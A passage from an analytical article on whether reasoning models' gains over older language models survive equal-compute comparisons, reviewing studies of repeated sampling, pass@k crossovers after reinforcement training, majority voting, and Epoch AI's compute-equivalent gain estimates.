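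Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The five attempts probably used more tokens than either single attempt, however.

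With total arithmetic held fixed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of mathematics word problems and one set of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always more efficient on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems.

Some of the most striking figures are suspect. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by modern standards, had 0.27% accuracy on MATH with one attempt and 57% coverage with 10,000. It surely didn't work out the answers to more than half of those competition problems. The grading checked only final answers, many of which are small whole numbers, so 10,000 attempts gave the model many chances to guess correctly. Luck helps much less on CodeContests, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and every Pythia model scored zero there even with 10,000 attempts.

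The MATH results also show that the benefit of more attempts depends heavily on the checker. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the correct answers using majority vote and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same increase in attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

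These results make it harder to attribute a gain on tasks with a good checker to o1's training, unless someone has also given the older model many attempts. They don't compare older models with reasoning models, which didn't yet exist as products.

### Nine models on eight tasks

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research made that comparison across a wide range of problems in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). They tested four conventional models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) and five reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking). In most cases they ran each model five times on every problem. They compared the conventional models' best-of-5 scores, which assume a perfect checker, with the reasoning models' average scores.

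Besides AIME and GPQA Diamond, the tasks were:

- Omni-MATH, with more than 4,000 olympiad-level problems.
- 3SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds.
- The travelling salesman problem, in which it must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.
- BA-Calendar, which asks for a meeting time that satisfies many constraints.
- Maze and SpatialMap, which ask questions about routes and positions described in text.

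| Task | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of 5 | Best conventional model, best of 5 | Best reasoning model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 74.2% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| SpatialMap | 66.4% | 78.2% | 87.7% | 83.8% |
| Maze | 45.1% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| BA-Calendar | 27.9% | 59.2% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| Travelling salesman | 10.2% | 19.6% | 38.8% | 56.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.9% | 40.1% | 61.4% | 85.0% |
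| 3SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 56.8% | 96.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 78.0% |

On GPQA, GPT-4o had the lowest best-of-5 score of any model, yet that score came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. Balachandran and colleagues conclude that a conventional model is highly likely to produce a line of reasoning as accurate as the best reasoning model's, and that simpler training could have produced the same gains.

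The GPQA figures don't support that. Each question has four options, so five random guesses include the right one 76.3% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The four conventional models scored between 74.2% and 75.8%, slightly below chance by this measure. They can do worse than chance because a model tends to repeat its wrong answers, while random guesses are independent. With only four options, a perfect checker rewards varied answers, so these scores are very weak evidence of whether a model could have reasoned its way to the answer.

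Maze and SpatialMap are also multiple-choice. So the three tasks on which the older models nearly caught up are the ones where a guess is most likely to be right. On the other five tasks, even the best conventional model with a perfect checker was at least 17 points behind.

However, five attempts still gave GPT-4o fewer tokens than o1 or o3-mini used in one. Weighting the study's token counts by the number of questions in each science gives about 370 tokens per GPQA question for GPT-4o, 3,500 for o1 and 7,200 for o3-mini. GPT-4o could therefore have made nine attempts with the tokens o1 used for one, and nineteen with those o3-mini used. Equalizing tokens would not make the GPQA comparison informative, since nine random guesses include the right option 92.5% of the time. It matters more on the open-ended tasks. GPT-4o scored 35.1% on 3SAT, against o3-mini's 96.1%, and would probably have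 scored higher with equal tokens.

How much lower depends on how GPT-4o's successes are spread across problems. If it had the same 13% chance on every 3SAT problem, five attempts would have solved about 50% of them, but they solved 35.1%. On AIME 2025, an equal chance on every problem would have given 31%, but the actual figure was 13.3%. GPT-4o's correct answers were concentrated on a small set of problems that it could solve fairly often, so extra attempts helped much less than expected from its average accuracy.

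Exposure to a test during training could also make older models look better at repeated sampling than they are. With five attempts, Llama 3.1 405B solved 64.8% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 10.0% of those from the 2025 exam, which came out after its training. Reasoning models also scored lower on the 2025 exam, but o1's average fell only from 80.2% to 73.3%.

### Up to 256 calls

Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o many more attempts at AIME 2025 and two sets of 100 travelling salesman problems, one easy and one hard. In the parallel version, it made up to 256 independent attempts, about 50 times as many as in the main experiment. In the sequential version, it made up to 32 attempts and received feedback from a critic after each failure. The critic was also GPT-4o, and it was given the correct answer but told not to reveal it.

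On the easy routes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95%, nearly matching o1, and feedback was more efficient than independent attempts. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on the hard routes. On AIME 2025, its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls, and independent attempts worked better than feedback.

The number of possible answers may explain much of this. The benchmark's easiest level has six cities and only 60 possible round trips, so 256 random guesses would include the shortest one 98.6% of the time. Its hardest level has thirteen cities and about 240 million round trips. AIME is in between, since its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

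GPT-4o's 95% also depended on a perfect checker that already had the solution, because verifying that a route is the shortest possible is about as hard as finding it. A 3SAT checker is easy to build, since a simple program can test whether an assignment satisfies every condition, but GPT-4o's five attempts usually included no correct assignment.

### Equal budgets without a checker

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test without a perfect checker. It compares Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a version of the same model that DeepSeek trained on R1's chains of thought. The two are the same size, so each token takes about the same compute. The study gave the ordinary version up to 256 attempts at problems from MATH, AIME and GPQA, and tried several ways of combining the answers without a trained scorer. Majority voting generally worked best.

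The ordinary version was competitive at very small budgets, but beyond those it never caught up, even with over ten times as much compute. When Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning model's thinking short, its accuracy fell towards the ordinary model's level. The training and the large token budget each helped little without the other, so the gain can't be divided neatly between them.

Wang and colleagues say the older model cannot escape its plateau "no matter how much inference compute is spent", which goes further than their evidence. A vote has to level off once the sample is large enough to show which answer is most common. The plateau shows that the model's most common answer is often wrong, but the model may still be able to produce the right one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trained scorers might narrow the gap.

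Althoubi's results support the same conclusion. On MATH-500, four non-reasoning models scored between 84.4% and 90.2% with one answer, and a vote among eight answers added 3.5 points on average. Four reasoning models scored between 94.8% and 96.4% with one answer. The trial didn't match token counts, and scores this close to 100% left room for only a small gap. On the much harder AIME, OpenAI's 64-answer vote raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%.

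A single model can also do better with one long line of reasoning than with a vote among several shorter ones. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems. One line of 256,000 tokens, with the model summarising its progress along the way, was significantly more accurate than a vote among sixteen lines of 16,000 tokens, which used the same total. This suggests that on hard mathematics, part of the benefit of long reasoning comes from building on earlier work, which separate attempts can't do.

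In everyday use, the difference in cost is often too small for voting to help much. *ActuBench* (2026) priced six models with thinking on and off, using hard multiple-choice questions for actuaries. Thinking added about 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost, while one model got slightly worse. At the average ratio, the price of one answer with thinking buys only two or three ordinary answers, and voting among so few rarely changes the result.

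### Agents and self-correction at equal cost

Repeated sampling has also done well against more elaborate ways of spending the same budget. Dong and Shigida compared methods on 216 Codeforces problems, all published after the models they tested, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. One method was to sample complete programs from a model repeatedly. Another was to run SWE-agent, a system that lets the model write code, run it in a terminal and fix its errors. A third was to run SWE-agent three times with a third of the money each time.

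Dong and Shigida found that independent attempts solved more problems than agents did at every budget, whether measured in dollars or calls. Caching made it cheaper for agents to re-read their earlier work, but they still solved fewer problems. On one problem examined more closely, an agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls because its history kept getting longer. Agents often got stuck on slow algorithms or kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work.

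The contest's judge checked the programs, which probably helped the independent attempts a great deal. Each attempt produced a new program for the judge to accept or reject, while a full agent run produced only one final program. Without such a judge, a user would have had to choose among dozens of programs.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, removed that advantage by comparing each method with majority voting that used the same total number of generated tokens. The methods included asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answer, or to debate with copies of itself. Mirzaei tested them on small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests.

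In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten required the model to judge or rewrite its own work. Only two of the ten remain reliably worse after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once, so the individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. One comparison varied only how the final answer was chosen. Mirzaei drew eight answers from a model, then either asked it to choose the best or took a vote among the same eight. On MATH-500, voting scored 11.3 points higher for the smallest model and 17.3 points higher for the middle one. For the largest, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

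Counting only generated tokens understated the compute used when the model picked its own answer, because it also had to read all eight solutions before choosing. When Mirzaei counted that reading too, the middle model's deficit on MATH-500 relative to voting with equal compute grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

Neither study directly compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Dong and Shigida use the same model in every arm of each comparison, though one of the models they test is the reasoning model o3. Mirzaei tested no reasoning models. Both studies show that independent sampling is a strong baseline, so it is a fair way to use an older model's budget. Mirzaei's results also suggest that small models gain little from instructions to check their own work. o1 learned to correct its mistakes through training, and prompting a model to do the same may be a poor substitute.

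Voting added little accuracy per token in Mirzaei's experiment. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, going from one answer to sixteen raised accuracy from 67.9% to 74.4% and token use from 536 to 8,578, a gain of about five points per tenfold increase. o1 gained around 30 points per tenfold increase on AIME, though the tests and models are too different for the ratio to mean much.

### Where cheap attempts are enough

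Many cheap attempts are most likely to recover the reasoning gain in programming with good tests and in formal proofs, where a checker exists and older models produce correct answers often enough for it to find them. ARC-AGI puzzles are similar, since a person can test GPT-4o's programs against each puzzle's worked examples. But in these areas the best evidence compares cheap conventional models with stronger conventional ones, so it shows that repeated attempts can produce a large gain, but not that this gain equals the one from reasoning.

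Formal proofs give another reason to doubt that long thinking is always necessary. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model that skipped its thinking and made several short attempts matched its usual accuracy on two sets of formal proofs with a quarter of the tokens. The model had still been trained to reason, so an older model might not have achieved the same result.

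On hard routes, the older model didn't catch up even with a perfect checker and 256 attempts. It was far behind after five attempts on 3SAT, olympiad mathematics and the 2025 AIME, but the gap at equal tokens is uncertain because none of these studies ran the older model for long enough on all three. On mathematics and science questions with no checker, more attempts don't close the gap, because the older model's most common answer stays wrong. Most questions people ask these models also have no checker, and on those the reasoning gain looks largely real at equal cost, provided the budget is big enough for the reasoning model to use.

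## A base model against its own reinforcement-trained version

OpenAI has published little about how it built o1, so comparing it with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of its reasoning training. Open models allow a cleaner test, in which researchers apply RLVR to a copy of a pretrained base model, then give both versions the same problems and the same number of attempts (k). Both have the same size, design and pretraining data, so any difference in their scores comes from the reinforcement learning. If the trained copy solves problems that the base model can't solve in hundreds of attempts, training has added something that extra sampling couldn't practically replace.

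### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained copies of these, with a correct final answer as the only reward. For programming and visual problems, the starting models had already received some further training, because RLVR tends to be unstable there without it. Most attempts could run to 16,384 tokens, and in mathematics each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

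The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model was nearly 30 points ahead with one attempt but fell behind its base model with many. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

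Reinforcement training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and zero. Average accuracy rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

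On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

A model could solve an AIME problem by luck, since 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without reasoning. Among the remaining problems, the base model had valid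 reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the crossover also appears in programming, where guessing helps much less.

Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. RLVR can only reinforce text the model itself writes, whereas distillation brings in reasoning from outside. The reasoning model in Wang and colleagues' equal-budget trial was also distilled, so its advantage is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

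Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes correct answers more likely without adding new ones, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Their runs of six RLVR algorithms are more consistent with such a limit than with training reducing the range of problems the model can solve. On 821 unseen olympiad problems, the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts, and the six trained versions solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three scoring slightly higher than the base model.

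### Reading the saving off the curves

If that conclusion is right, the benefit of RLVR is that the model needs fewer attempts to reach a given score. We can measure this benefit by taking a point on the trained model's pass@k curve and finding how many attempts the base model needs for the same score. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has suitable data for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 120 AIME problems. The base model's attempts below are interpolated between the paper's published points. The last column adjusts for the trained model's longer answers, which average 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model.

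| Attempts by trained model | Problems solved | Attempts base model needs | Saving in attempts | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 3.5 | 3.5× | 1.7× |
| 4 | 29.6% | 13 | 3.3× | 1.6× |
| 16 | 39.4% | 41 | 2.6× | 1.3× |
| 64 | 51.9% | 122 | 1.9× | 0.95× |
| 256 | 61.4% | 251 | 1.0× | 0.5× |

The trained model's saving over the base model shrinks as the budget grows, reaching 1× at the crossover. This happens at about 256 attempts when the budget is counted in attempts, but at only about 50 of the trained model's attempts when it is counted in tokens. The trained model reaches the crossover sooner in tokens because each of its attempts uses twice as many as the base model's. Comparisons at equal k, including those by Yue and colleagues, don't account for this difference in attempt length.

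Ord estimates that costs fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a 1.7-fold saving equals about five months of ordinary progress. If o1's training had produced only this saving, o1 would be close to the trend at equal cost.

However, these savings depend on a perfect checker. When the base model instead voted among 16 answers, it used eight times as many tokens as a single answer from the trained model and averaged 16.7% across the four years of AIME problems, compared with the trained model's 19.3%. The gap is only about three problems, so it could be chance, but without a checker the saving looks closer to eightfold than to twofold. If the vote's accuracy has already levelled off, more attempts would not close the gap. A user who can't check answers therefore learns very little from a crossover at large k about which model to buy.

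### How solid the crossover is

All points on a pass@k curve come from the same set of attempts, so a chance result can affect a long stretch of the curve. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, accepts a crossover only if, after correcting for testing many values of k, the trained model is significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one.

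Yang reran the comparison on 1,000 problems with four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves visibly crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three failed the test. The fourth passed narrowly, then failed after a further correction for the number of models tested. The crossovers may still be real, because a test on 1,000 problems will often miss a loss of about one point.

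The token limit also affects whether the curves cross. Base models often write longer or less orderly answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt, the starting model for DeepScaleR, a small open reasoning model, hit the limit on 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR itself, and the curves never crossed. At 16,000 tokens they visibly crossed, but the crossover passed the test only at 32,000.

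Yang then ran a cleaner test of four RLVR-trained models on 1,060 competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The four were trained from small models that had been distilled from R1 and could already write long chains of thought.

| Trained model | Lead over starting model, 1 attempt | Lead, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
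| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Of the four models, only the two smaller ones have statistically supported crossovers. For all four, the gap at 128 attempts is much smaller than the gain at one attempt.

The losses come from a small group of problems. Each trained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts, and solved about a dozen that the starting model never did. Training can also affect equally difficult problems differently. The starting model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

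Bad luck must explain some of these losses, but it can't explain all of them. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing another 128 attempts in a row. But in an earlier run with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL had failed 22 problems that its starting model could solve, and 13 of them still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts. On the lost problems in the main test, more than half of the trained models' answers were typically the same wrong one. When ProRL was given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to such a problem, only 17.2% of its attempts succeeded.

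Yang also trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four reinforcement-trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, but these gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. A version trained on written solutions finished significantly ahead of the base model, by 24 problems. These results agree with the earlier contrast between RLVR and distillation, though the differences are under one percentage point.

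### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another reply is that pass@k counts right answers that base models happen to reach through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count an attempt as a success only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement-trained version, using another language model to judge the reasoning several times per answer.

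The base model caught up on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorized.

Their theoretical argument explains why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. If correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, correct reasoning earns a higher average reward, and training makes it more common. The assumption is reasonable, but the result shows only that the model reasons correctly more often, not that it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

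The experiment is better evidence on that question, but it has limits. The judge was a small model distilled from R1, so it may handle a reasoning model's style better than a base model's looser writing. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems and got similar results under strict and lenient voting rules. The trained model showed little advantage on two easier mathematics sets and none on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found their 9-point gap. Faulty reasoning probably explains much of the base model's late catch-up on AIME, but it is a poor explanation for the crossover in programming.

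### When training does extend reach

Making a model more reliable at small steps may also enable it to solve long problems. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in a million. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, that chance becomes 12%. The base model could already do every step, but no practical number of attempts would have produced the full solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this case and supports it with experiments in which RLVR on simple subtasks produced longer lines of reasoning that the base model had lacked.

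Zhang and colleagues let the base model write but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on where such words are placed. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the trained model is statistically supported, so some of the trained model's narrowness seems avoidable.

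Much of the evidence that RLVR only brings out existing ability comes from familiar mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains from training on a single problem, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But a single random attempt already succeeded 23.5% of the time, so the problems were a weak test of whether training could add anything. In the same paper, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when grading ignored formatting.

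Results differ on less familiar tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which RLVR raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) likewise finds that RL widened the range of Zebra puzzles a model could solve; these logic problems are probably rare in pretraining data. ProRL's developers argued that long training across many kinds of task widens the range of problems a model can solve. ProRL's crossover on competition mathematics in Yang's test doesn't settle the question, because mathematics is where these results predict the least improvement.

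The difficulty of the training problems matters because of how RLVR learns. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then weights each attempt by

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every attempt fails, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a 1% success rate, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and at a 0.1% success rate, fewer than 1% do.

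In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) began each of three training rounds by giving the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve. They then trained it on 20 to 43 solutions from a teacher model and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@256 increased by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

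This shows that a training process that includes RLVR can raise both measures, but it doesn't show that RLVR alone raised them. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, and Cai and colleagues report no result that separates the effect of those solutions from the effect of the curriculum.

Their starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 23.3% within 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% with one attempt for the base version of that model. Something in the test, perhaps a tight token limit or a strict answer format, may have lowered the untrained models' scores. If so, part of the gain came from learning to finish in the required form. Ordinary RLVR also had very uneven effects in these tests. On AIME 2025 it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum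 did, but on a larger mathematics set it cut Llama's from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### What carries over to frontier models

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models might gain more from the same training. The evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead on AIME, and the curves never crossed. Yue and colleagues found a crossover on AIME for another model of that size. Yang's 7-billion-parameter models better preserved the range of problems they could solve than the 1.5-billion ones, but their training also differed.

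The amount and variety of training may matter more. In one run by Yue and colleagues, going from 150 to 450 steps raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but on unseen problems only from 25.1% to 28.3%. Pass@256 on the unseen problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. That decline may not continue with far more reinforcement learning, because this run used only 2,000 training problems and the growing gap between training and unseen problems looks like overfitting. A lab with a large and varied supply of problems, chosen to stay near the limit of the model's ability, would be training under the conditions in which the small experiments found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

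Frontier developers can also combine reinforcement learning with training on written solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1, so the limits of RLVR alone may not apply to the finished model. The small models still show that a large rise in single-attempt accuracy can come with almost no change in the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, and o1's published scores can't rule out the same pattern. Measuring how much sampling reinforcement learning saves for o1 would take hundreds of attempts per problem from the same network before and after that training, and OpenAI hasn't released the earlier version.

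## How much training compute the gain was worth

Outside researchers don't have the network that o1 started from, but they can still ask how much larger a training run OpenAI would have needed to reach o1's scores without reasoning training. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses the answer as a multiple of the older model's training compute. It puts a 27-point rise on GPQA Diamond and a 65-point rise on AIME in the same unit. It also allows a comparison with the old trend, because developers had been raising scores for years by using more training compute.

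### From a score to an amount of compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to compare ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts or access to tools. The CEG is C′/C, where C is the model's training compute and C′ is the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

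One of their examples needs no curve-fitting. Google trained all its PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On two sets of math word problems, prompting the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to reason step by step raised its score more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The CEG of step-by-step prompting on those problems was therefore about 540/62, or 9.

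For reasoning models, Epoch AI fitted a curve. It collected the training compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped function f that gives the score for any amount of compute C. It then paired each reasoning model with the older model it probably came from, and solved

f(C*) = the reasoning model's score

for C*, the compute at which the curve reaches that score. Dividing C* by the older model's compute gives the CEG.

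The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, because a standard S-curve then becomes a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.2 to the log-odds, and that the older model scores 50% and the reasoning model 76%. Their log-odds are 0 and 1.15. The gain is therefore worth 1.15/1.2 = 0.96 tenfold increases, or about 9 times as much training compute (10^0.96 ≈ 9).

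Small errors in the inputs change the CEG a lot. If the reasoning model had scored 73%, the CEG would be 6.7, and at 79% it would be 12.7. The slope of the curve matters even more. Halving the slope squares the CEG, so if a tenfold increase in training compute added only 0.6 to the log-odds, the same rise from 50% to 76% would be worth about 83 times the compute.

### A central estimate of ten

Epoch AI's method gives o1 at its high setting a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of roughly 9 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI also applied the method to a mock AIME, to MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set), and to several other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates range from about 1 to 100, centered around 10. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly more than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, at least on these tests.

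The CEG also varies between tests for a single model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, it was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models had larger CEGs on mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's had larger CEGs on MATH.

Epoch AI compared average scores for reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark where it had pairs. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, which means a CEG of about 1, and scored more than five points higher on most of the others. They were hardly better at creative writing but did notably better on VPCT, which uses images, so the gain isn't confined to text with checkable answers. The share of real work that benefits could still be smaller than nine-tenths, because benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily verified answers, which suit reinforcement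 learning best.

Epoch AI calls several parts of its method suspicious. It had to guess which models to pair. o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For the Claude estimate, Epoch AI assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the underlying model in other ways, the estimate counts those improvements as gains from reasoning training.

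Most families also had too few models. Epoch AI couldn't fit a usable curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and it had no compute estimates for Gemini. DeepSeek also trained V3, the obvious "before" model for R1, partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model, so V3 already had some of the gain that a comparison with R1 is meant to measure.

Other algorithmic progress probably pushes the estimate down. Later models in a family usually have better training methods as well as more compute, so a curve fitted to them is steeper than compute alone would make it, and the resulting CEG is too small. In the invented case, if half of the 1.2 came from better methods, the true CEG would be 83 instead of 9. That correction is extreme, but it shows why Epoch AI's range covers a factor of a hundred.

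Very large CEGs also describe training runs that nobody could carry out, since there may not be enough text for them. CEG is worst at measuring gains that let a model do new tasks, because it is undefined if no amount of ordinary training would enable the older model to do the task. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues left out agents that play Minecraft or plan chemical experiments.

### The cost that the formula leaves out

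Both terms in C′/C are amounts of training compute. A method that makes every answer a hundred times as long has the same CEG as one that gets the same score with no extra tokens. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this by listing inference compute in a separate column. These are some of their estimates:

| Improvement | CEG on tests where it worked well | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
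| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 1× |
| Step-by-step prompting | over 9 | 10× |
| Writing 100 solutions and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | over 26 | 200× |
| An agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | over 10 | about 80× |

By this accounting, tool use adds no inference compute, while the tree-searching agent multiplies inference compute by 80 and has a smaller lower bound on its compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The two look similar when compared only by CEG.

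Step-by-step prompting, the closest predecessor of o1, gave a CEG of 9 or more on many tests for about ten times the tokens, and over 67 on a simple letter-joining task. Reasoning training has a central CEG estimate of about 10 and often needed a larger increase in tokens. However, the older models that Epoch AI used already wrote out their steps on hard problems, so the gain from reasoning training came on top of the gain from prompting. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from prompting on other tests and with more recent models.

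Epoch AI recognized that its estimates of compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depend on how long the reasoning models think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to have a larger CEG with a larger token limit. The central estimate of 10 therefore combines the gain from training with the gain from the extra tokens.

### Splitting the Claude gain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. It calculated one compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for the move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without thinking, and others for the moves to 3.7 with three different thinking limits. Dividing each CEG with thinking by the one without gives the part due to thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would mean about 3.2 times from training and 3.2 times from longer thinking.

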